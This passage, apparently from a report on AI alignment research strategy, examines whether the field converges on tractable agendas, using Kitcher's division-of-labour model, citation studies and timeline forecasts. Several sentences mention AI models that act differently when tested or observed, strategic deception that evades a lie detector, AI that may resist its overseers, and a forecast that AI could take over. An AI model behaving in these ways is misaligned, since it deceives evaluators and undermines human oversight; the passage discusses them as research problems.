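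The car circuit is awkward for defenders of convergence, whoever is right about neurons. Convergence makes replication possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it. Here one striking example seems to have helped turn a field towards a new method without a second example of the same kind. If the reading of the circuit was wrong, researchers made a correlated error without any help from chatbots.

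### Do fields converge on what is easy?

The reconstruction score was easy to compute and improve, and critics think alignment researchers generally choose directions for this kind of ease. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would acquire a paradigm and speed up. Some paradigm formation did happen, but Wentworth thinks most of the field settled on easy problems rather than plausible bottlenecks to human survival.

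The explanation is mainly selection. Alice, an imaginary newcomer, works on how to get a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months, she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders continue to fund him. The field can fill up with people like Bob even if everyone is sensible and honest.

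Wentworth adds that AI companies will tend to endorse whichever safety theory is compatible with developing AI quickly, and that people turn away from a hard problem when they can't see where to start. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form a largely separate community.

Reviewers on the forum where the essay appeared disagreed with much of it. One argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation by tractability, and that most of the essay is a complaint about other people's taste from someone who loves physics-style research. Another found the account of flinching insightful, but thought that researchers can do great work by following their curiosity without confronting the central problem directly. Some theorists share Wentworth's worries but think that people who reject mainstream methods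 should show that they can do better, because those methods at least find things in real networks.

Few people may work on agent foundations partly because of one organisation's verdict, and not only because the work is hard. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* recalls that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered the agenda, essentially declared defeat, and that many people took this to mean the whole approach was doomed.

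Wentworth assumes that the field is streetlighting and tries to explain why, so the essay offers a mechanism but very little evidence. Wentworth also concedes that the easy problems might be the right ones. But the mechanism is plausible, and AI could strengthen it. If agents can produce results like Bob's in an afternoon while Alice still has nothing to show, funders who reward visible output will favour Bob even more.

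Two large interpretability teams dropped a goal while they were still producing papers on it, which looks at first like a counterexample. Wentworth could answer that they moved to work that is even easier to measure. Google DeepMind would say that this work is closer to real safety problems, and both descriptions may be accurate.

A harsher version of the criticism is that tractable alignment work can end up serving another goal. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) argues that a pragmatic approach to alignment helped the leading companies build more powerful AI. Its main example is training on human feedback, which alignment researchers developed partly for safety reasons and which was later used in ChatGPT. In one early result, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a 175-billion-parameter model that was not. The technique worked and many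 people built on it, so the direction was promising by the usual signs. One of its developers has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it, and *What just happened?* is a participant's interpretation of events. Still, the example illustrates how a field can quickly accumulate results that serve something other than its stated aim.

### What happened to computer science after its breakthroughs

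Computer science is a much larger example of a field converging on directions that clearly worked. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025, using the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly their main keywords were distributed. The coefficient is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It barely changed for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

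Authors also switched between AI, systems and theory 918,862 times, and 53.81% of those switches were into AI. This share makes the shift look larger than it was, because it includes people who left AI and later returned. But AI gained more people than it lost in every year of the data.

Lu and colleagues then treated each noun in a title or abstract as an idea that becomes active once enough papers use it and inactive after three years of disuse. The number of new ideas surged after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom, and again after the Transformer. Each breakthrough also raised the number of ideas the field could apparently sustain. Both times, the number of active ideas later fell below that level, more sharply after the Transformer. A similar decline may have begun for language models, though Lu and colleagues say the period is too short for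 a definite claim.

Both defenders and critics of convergence can cite these results. In the years after a breakthrough, convergence came with more new ideas, at least within AI. But the variety of approaches in the field then shrank, and the next breakthrough may depend on some of those that disappeared. Neural networks, for example, were a minority programme for decades after an earlier consensus largely discarded them.

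The evidence that lost variety slows later progress is thin. There have been only three breakthroughs to compare, and Lu and colleagues don't show that any of them arrived later because the field had narrowed. Nouns are also a rough proxy for ideas, since a maturing field may just be settling on standard terms. Lu and colleagues consider the Kuhnian reply that concentration is typical of normal science and can be efficient. They answer that a field can exploit its paradigm while keeping the variety that a successor paradigm will need, and that its institutions determine whether it does.

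Peer review data also bear on the claim that convergence makes work easier to check. Across 73,089 reviews, reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues suspect that large numbers of newcomers have become reviewers and that papers increasingly use AI methods outside reviewers' expertise. If they are right, a field can converge faster than it can train people to evaluate the work.

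### Promising or merely tractable?

A direction is tractable if people who work on it get results, and promising if those results also bring the field closer to its aims. Google DeepMind proposes a practical way to tell the difference. Researchers choose a meaningful intermediate goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them, and then a task on current models that tracks progress toward it. They should ask whether success on the task would make them believe they had moved closer to the goal. Reconstruction error failed this test because nobody could say what a lower error meant.

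A task can also seem suitable at first and later stop being informative. In Google DeepMind's example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. Researchers therefore have to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal.

This test is unfair to some good research. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before developing them. Google DeepMind allows for curiosity but aims to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that can validate the results. Hardly any work in agent foundations could meet that deadline.

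People inside the agenda should also not be the only judges, because they chose both the goal and the task. The evidence of progress is stronger when researchers from another camp, who had no stake in the method, accept that the problem was important and that the result solves part of it. The tool for reading activations has partly met this standard, because other methods confirmed something it found in a real audit. Weak-to-strong supervision is tractable because it has a clear score, but it is promising only to those who accept a weak model as a stand-in for a human overseer.

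Agent foundations is in nearly the opposite position. A good theory of what makes two goals the same would matter to many alignment researchers, but nobody has a test that would soon show whether the work is succeeding. The lack of a test is a fair reason not to send hundreds of people into the field now, but it is much weaker evidence that the direction is wrong, since a correct but difficult approach could also lack such a test for years.

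## When should a field concentrate its effort, and when should it spread it?

A field can put researchers on an agenda without believing it is the best one. Whether that makes sense depends on how much another researcher would add to the leading agenda compared with how much they would add elsewhere. Philosophers of science have built models of this choice that explain fairly well when convergence is efficient and when it is a mistake, at least in fields that can recognise success.

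### Why someone should work on the second-best idea

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build tinker-toy models. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so each of them uses X-rays. But only model-building could have found the structure, so they have not found it.

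Each chemist reasoned well, but the group did badly because once dozens of people are taking X-ray photographs, one more person doing so barely improves the odds of success, whereas the first model-builder would improve them a lot. Kitcher thinks real sciences have benefited from people who ignored the odds. Joseph Priestley defended the phlogiston theory of burning after nearly all other chemists had given it up. Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that nothing could move continents. Both may have been unreasonable, but their fields were better off for having a few people like them.

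Kitcher's chemists know the odds, but most researchers have to find them out. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains an influential model of this by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that, unknown to them, works 50.1% of the time. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug currently looks better and learns from their own results and those of colleagues. If every doctor hears from all the others, a run of bad luck can persuade all of them to drop the new drug. Nobody then collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, a few will probably keep using the new drug until its results improve. The group benefits from "transient diversity", meaning that its members disagree long enough to test both options properly.

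Some philosophers concluded from this that scientists should communicate less. But when Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with other settings, they found that sparse communication helps only when the question is hard because there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are almost equally good. With six doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, sparse communication raised the chance of finding the better drug by about 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and by effectively zero when it worked 53% of the time. With 100 doctors and the original drugs, the fully connected group found the better drug 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The sparse group always found it, but took 1,977 rounds on average.

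Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that a field can nearly always do better than reducing communication, for example by collecting more data or testing options that look inferior. Transient diversity itself was beneficial across models. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, similarly reports that varied search helps on hard problems, matters little on easy ones, and often delays agreement. Researchers may also explore too little if left to themselves, because whoever tries an unpromising option gives up work on a more promising one, while everyone shares the benefit.

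The disputed parts of alignment look like the hard case because they have few researchers and little clear data. But the doctors all agree on what a cure is, whereas alignment researchers disagree about what would count as success.

### Adding an AI adviser

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates what happens when everyone consults the same AI. Each of 100 researchers makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to approach a problem, and the value of each decision depends on several of the others. The AI can advise on ten of the 20 decisions. It recommends whatever the most successful researcher chose for those ten, regardless of what the researcher asking has decided about the other ten.

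This advice reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average. It still helped when the ten decisions were largely independent of one another and researchers asked for it only moderately often. When the decisions were entangled, it made little difference at best and did harm if researchers used it heavily.

All the researchers made fast progress at first. Those who could explore only five of the decisions on their own kept a small gain, but among those who could explore 15, the early gain often became a loss because the community had settled on a mediocre approach too soon. Early productivity gains from AI are therefore weak evidence that convergence is harmless. Advice tailored to each researcher's other decisions helped under a much wider range of conditions than untailored advice did.

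Choosing a training method within iterative alignment may be close to the independent case. Choosing a benchmark depends more on other choices, because a good benchmark for one account of the problem can be useless for another. The simulation probably understates how hard it is to give advice across agendas, because its researchers always know whether a change has improved their work.

### An illustration with two agendas

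A small version of Kitcher's model shows how the size of the workforce matters. The numbers are invented.

A field has 100 researchers and two agendas, at most one of which is sound. A is sound with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2. If an agenda is sound, n researchers succeed in time with probability 1 − e^(−n/k). A larger k means harder work or less time. With n people on A and the rest on B, the field's chance of success is

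P = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−n/k)) + 0.2 × (1 − e^(−(100−n)/k))

and the best number to put on A, unless the formula gives more than 100, is

n = 50 + (k/2) × ln(0.5/0.2)

When k is 20, that is about 59 people on A and 41 on B.

| | All 100 on A | 59 on A, 41 on B |
|---|---|---|
| k = 20 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| k = 200 | 0.20 | 0.165 |
| k = 20, but B is really the likelier agenda | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| k = 200, but B is really the likelier agenda | 0.08 | 0.14 |

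Suppose a field of 100 people assigns them one at a time. The first person on A adds two and a half times as much as the first person on B would, but each further person on A adds less. Once A has enough people for a 60% chance of success if it is sound, the next person adds more on B. When k is 20, A reaches that point with 18 people, and the field should split the other 82 equally between the agendas. When k is 200, A would need 183 people to reach it, so the field should put everyone on A. The best choice switches from spreading to concentrating at a k of about 109. Some alignment researchers believe that the leaders of an agenda barely speed each other up. If so, the leading agenda gains little from more leaders after the first few, and the case for spreading is stronger.

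Scarce labour therefore favours concentration, but AI could make labour much less scarce. If it multiplied every researcher's output by ten, k would fall from 200 to 20, and a field that was right to concentrate would then do better to spread its effort. This weakens defences of convergence that cite AI's productivity gains, because those gains are a reason to try more agendas.

The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and current estimates are much lower. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. In the example, that would reduce k from 200 to about 118, and putting everyone on A would still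 be slightly better. But the estimate covers AI progress at one company, and alignment research may have sped up by more or less.

The speed-up may also be uneven. Suppose AI multiplies output tenfold on A, where agents can run the experiments, and does nothing for B. The best division is then about 68 to 32, but it raises the chance of success only from 0.50 to 0.51. People move to B because they would add little to A, but they get little done on B either. Spreading people across agendas is worth much more if somebody also makes AI useful for the agendas it currently helps least.

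The bottom half of the table shows what happens if the field has the two probabilities swapped. At k = 20, concentrating on A then gives a 0.20 chance of success, while the split gives 0.63. Even at k = 200, moving someone to B is justified if the chance of a swap is more than about 22%. Defenders of concentration can reply that a careful estimate of 0.5 already allows for this possibility, but researchers who all got their estimates from similar models may not allow for it enough.

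### Does ambition keep a field spread out?

Kitcher also considered scientists who care only about winning a prize, which everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of getting. These scientists would avoid crowded methods. In the example with k = 20, about 79 would settle on A and 21 on B, for a 0.62 chance of success. That is close to the best possible result and much better than the 0.50 that the high-minded researchers get by all choosing the likelier method.

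This works only if the rewards go to whoever succeeds. If researchers get jobs and grants simply for working on A, they have no reason to leave it when it gets crowded. Funders who relied on the same model to judge proposals could easily create such a system by accident.

### What if an agenda needs a minimum number of people?

In the example, the first researcher on B is the most useful. But a real agenda may not make progress until it has someone to develop the theory, someone to test it, and colleagues who understand it well enough to find errors. Kitcher also considers this case, in which the chance of success rises slowly as researchers join, then quickly, and then levels off.

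Suppose B achieves nothing with fewer than 30 people, and k is 20. The 59 to 41 split still works. But if 12 of the 41 leave for A, the field's chance of success drops from 0.65 to 0.49. Nearly all of that drop comes from the twelfth departure, which leaves B with 29 people. Gradual convergence can therefore do little damage for years, then a lot at once when an approach falls below its minimum size.

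If each agenda needs a minimum number of people to make progress, a field can also spread its effort too thinly. Ten agendas with ten people each would achieve nothing if each needed 30. If both A and B needed 60, the field could staff only one and should choose A. Supporters of an unconventional agenda should therefore be able to say roughly how many people it needs. Nobody has established, for example, whether the five or so people working on aligning to context are enough.

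A research agenda that has fallen below its minimum size is hard to rebuild one person at a time. In Kitcher's model, a lone scientist who leaves the popular method gains nothing, so everyone stays, even when all would do better if some left. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A funder could do the same by paying for a team of six for three years instead of funding six people separately, each of whom would have to justify an unusual choice of agenda.

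AI agents might lower the minimum number of people an agenda needs by doing its programming and experiments. They are less likely to replace a colleague who understands a new theory well enough to say where it fails.

### How much time does the field have?

Time works much like labour in the example. If success depends on total researcher-years, 100 people with one year are in the same position as ten people with ten years. A field should therefore concentrate its effort if it expects to have little time and spread it if it expects decades, but forecasts made in 2026 of how much time remains differ by more than 20 years.

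Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. Before METR's estimate, even the member with the earliest forecast gave such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes other reactions to the same estimate. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical.

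The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave much later dates. The median expert expected AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) expected this by 2047. Both dates are conditional on it happening before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance.

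The forecasts don't directly contradict each other. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than outperforming lawyers, accountants and everyone else, and the panel answered in April and May, months before METR's estimate. Some evidence also suggests the panel was too cautious. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

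The field can divide its effort without first settling how much time it has. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the field has very little time (k = 200) or plenty (k = 20). The best division is then about 66 people on A and 34 on B, which gives an average chance of success of 0.41, compared with 0.35 if everyone works on A. Spreading effort slightly lowers the chance of success in the short case, where the field will probably fail anyway, and raises it a lot in the long one. In this example, someone would need to be about 95% sure of the short case for putting everyone on A to be the best choice.

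The forecasts for 2027 are early because AI is speeding up research, and that speedup could also partly offset the effect of short timelines. If alignment research sped up as much as other research, one calendar year could contain several years of work, but it is unclear whether that will happen. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody knows how productive safety research is, and that extra time is valuable only if research turns it into protection. In the example, nobody knows k, and a delay in AI development reduces k only if the added months produce useful work.

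A field can also change its division of labour as time runs out. PrimeScientist (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system for AI research agents, does this automatically by increasingly favouring higher-scoring research plans as its budget runs down. If one plan scores twice as high as another, the odds of choosing it over the other are 2 to 1 at the start, 4 to 1 when half the budget is left, and about 1,000 to 1 when a tenth is left. Across 12 AI research tasks, PrimeScientist scored 10.3% higher than a simpler system that always continued from its current best version, and needed about half as many attempts. It also did better overall than versions that didn't adapt to the remaining budget.

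This is decent evidence for spreading early and concentrating late, but every attempt in these tests received a score. Researchers also need months or years to change agendas and will rarely know how much of the budget is left.

### Can a field revive an agenda it has dropped?

If a field could restart an abandoned agenda without delay, it wouldn't need to keep anyone working on it in the meantime. In the example with k = 20, everyone could work on A for the first 59% of the available time and on B for the remaining 41%. The chance of success would be 0.65, the same as if they had split up from the start. But if restarting B took a fifth of the available time, the best schedule would give only a 0.61 chance. If it took longer than the time remaining, the field couldn't return to B after dropping it.

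Fields have revived abandoned hypotheses, but slowly. In the first half of the twentieth century, some doctors thought bacteria caused stomach ulcers. Researchers then concentrated on stomach acid for decades until, in the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium responsible. Philosophers often use the case to argue for pursuing several hypotheses at once. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) does the same, and argues that groups of AI agents need diversity at least as much as groups of people do.

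The hypothesis that bacteria cause peptic ulcers was correct but had almost no support for decades. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before 1954 and found that hardly anyone was working on the hypothesis by then. A large study in 1954, which used an unsuitable staining method and found no bacteria, is usually blamed for turning everyone against it, but the case isn't good evidence that one widely shared result can destroy a research programme. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, others couldn't replicate their results, and treatments that reduced acid worked fairly well, which probably made research on bacteria look unnecessary.

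Radomski and colleagues also argue that such complete abandonment is rare, because some scientists usually keep defending a good theory. This is mildly reassuring about alignment, but historians can identify a wrongly abandoned idea only if someone later revives it, so the record omits those that nobody revived.

Neural networks are a more encouraging case. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in a book that the simplest networks have strict limits, and for years most AI researchers preferred programs that manipulate symbols. Interest in neural networks returned in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to train networks with several layers. It faded again in the 1990s, as support vector machines and similar methods often worked better and were easier to analyse. Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others kept working on neural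 networks. In 2012, Hinton and two of his students built AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

The researchers who revived neural networks had spent decades learning which networks would train, and had taught their students, so nobody had to reconstruct the agenda from old papers. But AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled images and fast graphics processors. Neither existed in the 1980s, so hundreds more researchers then might not have brought the breakthrough much closer. The case supports keeping a small, competent group on an unpopular agenda until circumstances change, but it is weak evidence for giving that agenda half the field. People remember the case because the minority turned out to be right, so it may not be typical.

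AI could make it easier to revive an old research agenda. Agents could collect its papers, rewrite its code for modern machines and repeat its main experiments in days. PrimeScientist stores each plan and its results so far separately from the agent that carries it out, so that it can return to a neglected direction later. If alignment researchers recorded their abandoned projects this carefully, restarting one might take weeks instead of years.

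Much of what a research group knows is never written down, such as which approaches its members tried for a month and dropped, and which objections sound fatal but aren't. Fazelpour and colleagues similarly argue that personalised AI advice works only if researchers document the human and organisational factors that they usually leave unstated. Agent foundations would lose more knowledge when its researchers leave than an agenda that consists mainly of code and experiments, because much of the skill lies in noticing when a precise definition fails to capture the intended concept.

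Losing a research agenda matters more when the field has less time to recover it. If AI systems take over most research in 2027, an agenda that closes now would have little chance to return before then, unless AI made restarting it very quick. If the field has until 2050, it could lose an agenda and recover it, but recovery would be much faster if a few people who understood the agenda could still help.

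## Can models show researchers ideas from outside their own lab or subcommunity?

They can, and some evidence suggests that scientists who use language models read and cite slightly more widely. There is much less evidence that they then work on different things. The potential benefit of outside ideas also depends on how closed the field already is, so the fair comparison is with alignment research as it exists rather than with a field of independent thinkers.

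### How divided is the field?

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measured how separate AI safety research, which is mostly about losing control of powerful systems, is from AI ethics research, which is mostly about bias and other present harms. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped who had co-authored papers with whom. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with the 21.5% that would have been connected if the "safety" and "ethics" labels had been random.

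The divide is probably less stark than the first figure suggests. About half of those authors counted as mixed because their papers contained terms from both sides. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities, but shuffling the community labels still gave 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the network's overall structure rather than from the divide.

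Jha and colleagues cite Roytburg and Miller's study as evidence that each community mostly cites its own work, but Roytburg and Miller counted co-authors and deliberately left citations out. They acknowledge that people who never write together may still influence each other. The two teams also recommend nearly opposite remedies. Jha and colleagues want major conferences to separate the kinds of alignment work and choose reviewers for each, whereas Roytburg and Miller want joint tracks and mixed review panels.

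*Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) describes another split within technical work, between behavioural approaches, which look only at a model's inputs and outputs, and representational ones, which look at what happens inside it. It describes limited communication between the two groups and quotes other researchers' complaints about diverging terminology. Part of the cause is that some companies keep their models' weights private, so outsiders can study only the models' behaviour.

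Reis and La Cava worry that a developer who both trains and tests a model on its behaviour might never notice that it behaves well only when observed. They would rather use different kinds of methods for training and checking, much as an immune system relies on several kinds of cell. They argue for this but offer no measurements, and the two kinds of method are less separate inside the largest labs. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, used both.

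*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) grouped the terms in peer-reviewed AI safety papers into four clusters, including one on controlling agents safely in uncertain environments and one that reflects the growing role of cybersecurity. Engineers in these more distant areas may have useful methods that an alignment researcher has never come across.

### How uniform is it?

A field can split into camps and still depend on the same few sources of money and ideas. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on "navigating transformative AI". A small circle of like-minded donors pays for many of the programmes that train newcomers, including MATS, which pairs them with mentors. Coefficient Giving also funds Arb Research's survey of the field and Transformer itself,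 so even the people who describe alignment research partly depend on its money.

Many alignment researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area and publish on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, which they can join only by earning the trust of existing members. When the AI professor David Krueger asked people outside academia why they avoided mainstream venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

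Transformer warns that people in such a community may mistake groupthink for truth and gather around a few ideas, but it also reports advantages. Alex Altair, who vetted applicants for the agent-foundations group Dovetail, says taking on somebody familiar is much easier than checking a stranger. Also, people who expect very capable AI within a few years may not want to wait months for a conference to review their work.

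The Transformer article relies on interviews and examples. A shared funder also doesn't necessarily impose a shared agenda. Arb Research, for example, lists Coefficient Giving as a funder of projects as different as making models forget dangerous knowledge and working out a mathematical theory of learning agents. A growing share of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences also comes from people with no visible tie to the community the article describes.

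*Methodology*, from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, explains how Arb Research made its 2025 survey and counts about 70 agendas. The survey's staffing estimates for some of these agendas show that people are spread unevenly across them.

| Agenda | What its researchers do | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by optimising their outputs | More than 500 |
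| Safeguards | Add filters and monitors around a model | More than 100 |
| Synthetic data | Generate training examples of good behaviour | 50–150 |
| Control | Get useful work from AI that may resist its overseers | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how systems form concepts | 1–10 |
| Aligning to context | Fit AI to human practices and institutions | 5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of aligned agents | 3 |

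These are rough guesses. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the whole technical field at about 600 full-time staff, which is hard to reconcile with Arb Research's count of more than 500 in iterative alignment alone. The two probably differ in whom they include. The growth analysis lists only 15 people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, whereas Arb Research includes the companies' post-training teams. Theory is tiny in both counts. The growth analysis lists three active organisations in agent foundations, with eight people in total.

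Counting agendas may also overstate their variety. *Orthodox Problems*, from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists 24 agendas that could help with specifying human values, but only six that could help with building systems that accept correction or shutdown.

### The case for models as go-betweens

Defenders of AI-assisted research see this insularity as a reason to use models more. An alignment researcher gets most ideas from people they know and papers they have time to read, and both are likely to come from one camp. A leading model has been trained on papers and forum posts from every camp, and on material from fields that none of them follow closely. It can also answer follow-up questions at any hour, which a busy expert in another field usually can't.

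Models can also translate between vocabularies. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers who study "transparency" and safety researchers who study "interpretability" are both addressing the difficulty of seeing how a model works. Similarly, "accountability" and "scalable oversight" both concern how people supervise complex systems. Someone who searches for one term may never find work that uses the other, but a model can connect them from a description of the problem.

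For example, a safety researcher might ask how to supervise a system when the people it affects disagree about what it should do. A model could suggest participatory design, a family of methods for involving those people in decisions about the system. Roytburg and Miller propose combining scalable oversight with participatory design, because scalable oversight needs some account of human values and participatory design offers a way to get one.

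Models have no career tied to a school of thought. A professor who has spent ten years on a method has an obvious reason to steer students towards it, just as a rival has to steer them away. A model can explain both positions without risking funding or friendships, but it can still have biases of its own or favour the methods of the company that trained it.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also raises the possibility that models might give outsiders a substitute for "invisible colleges", the informal networks where scientists learn much of what they need to know, including how to design experiments and find their way around a field. This could be especially valuable in alignment, where knowing people in Berkeley or London helps so much. Alignment researchers also post many half-finished ideas on public forums, from which models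 can learn. But it is only a hypothesis that models could replace these networks for outsiders, and models can't pass on knowledge that nobody wrote down.

In Transformer's article, some researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing methods from their field. A model that knows both literatures could probably point this out quickly if a newcomer asked whether a method was new, but someone who doesn't suspect that another field has worked on the problem may never ask.

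### What users of language models read and cite

The best evidence that models broaden reading comes from Kusumegi and colleagues, who studied reading and citing separately. For reading, they used records of 246 million views and downloads on the preprint site arXiv. They compared how the documents people reached through Bing and through Google changed after February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to Bing, its search engine.

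Visitors from Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate than the comparison with Google predicted, and the papers they opened were about two months newer and had fewer citations. This counts against the fear that AI search sends everyone to older, highly cited work. But the records show which search engine a visitor used, not whether the chatbot suggested the document. People who started using Bing to try the chatbot may also have had unusual interests, which the comparison with Google doesn't by itself rule out.

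Kusumegi and colleagues linked 2.1 million preprints to 101.6 million citations. They counted an author as a language model user starting with their first abstract whose wording looked AI-assisted, and compared users with authors who had no such abstract. Users became 11.9% more likely to cite books, although the effect was not significant on SSRN, the archive for social science, law and the humanities. The works users cited were four to five months newer on average and had 2.34% lower citation impact.

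These effects are mostly small, and they don't show that anyone found ideas from outside their own community. A new, little-cited paper may come from a colleague in the same lab. Kusumegi and colleagues mention the idea that models could help people work across disciplines only as a topic for future research. The results also don't show whether different users found different obscure papers. If a model gave a thousand people the same little-known paper, each of them would appear to be exploring the literature widely.

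The data end in June 2024, before models that reason at length and search on their own became common, so current effects could be larger or reversed. The main comparison of authors also left out core AI fields, where many alignment papers would fall.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) that the way the study dates adoption can make researchers' output appear to rise even if AI has no effect. Someone who has just "adopted" AI must, by definition, have had no AI-flagged paper the month before, so that month looks unusually unproductive. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues reply in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) that output still rises in four analyses designed to avoid this problem. In one, output rose by 17% to 25% between early 2022 and early 2024, while the same test on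 pre-ChatGPT data found essentially no change.

That dispute is about how much people write. It probably doesn't undermine the citation results, because it isn't obvious why an artificially unproductive month would make people's reference lists newer or less conventional. But Kusumegi and colleagues claim only associations. People don't take up AI at random, and a scientist who is moving into a new area might both cite unfamiliar work and ask a chatbot for help with it.

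Other research on citations is mixed. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that AI-assisted papers cite more works, on a wider range of topics, than other papers from the same period. This comes closer to measuring whether people look outside their own area, although longer reference lists usually cover more topics anyway. According to the article, some of the extra citations may also have little to do with the argument.

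*Citing Less Critically* (2026) describes earlier studies in which language models recommended references. The recommendations resembled human citation habits but favoured high-impact work even more strongly. These findings may not contradict those of Kusumegi and colleagues. A model that answers from memory will tend to name papers that many others have discussed, whereas one connected to a search engine can retrieve a paper that hardly anyone has mentioned. Authors can also decline to cite the famous papers a model suggests.

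*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined changes in the language of papers, including vocabulary variety and the density of scientific terms, and concluded that the overall effect on research was still limited. This is a reason not to expect a large effect in either direction. Topics could have changed while the language stayed stable, but an upheaval would probably have changed the language too.

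### AI ideas in a chain of human ideas

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) gives defenders more direct support. Its experiment resembles an insular field more closely than most creativity studies do, because participants learned from each other.

The 844 volunteers, from 48 countries, thought of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire. Before answering, they ranked a set of examples. In the control condition, these were the six most recent ideas from a chain of earlier participants, so each person's answer became an example for the next few people. In the other conditions, ideas from ChatGPT replaced a few or many of the human examples, with or without an AI label.

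Ideas in the human-only chains became more alike as the chains went on. Chains with many AI examples did not show this convergence, and the difference in trend was statistically significant. The full set of ideas was also more varied when people saw many AI examples. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference from the control condition, the effect was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without them. Seeing only a few AI examples had little or no effect. The ideas did not become more creative, according to an automated score that agrees fairly well with human ratings.

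Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that AI ideas interrupted people's tendency to settle on variations of what they had just seen. If so, a forum whose members mostly read each other might benefit in the same way. The result also differs from studies where people create things with AI, which show a small loss of variety on average. In most of those studies, people worked with a model on their own task, whereas here they saw AI ideas mixed in with human ones.

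There are good reasons not to apply this directly to alignment. Participants spent about two and a half minutes on each answer, and they had no half-finished project to abandon when they took up a new idea. Each chain also restarted after 20 people. Over a longer period, ideas from one model might stop being surprising and become part of what everyone already thinks.

### Two attempts to map the field with models

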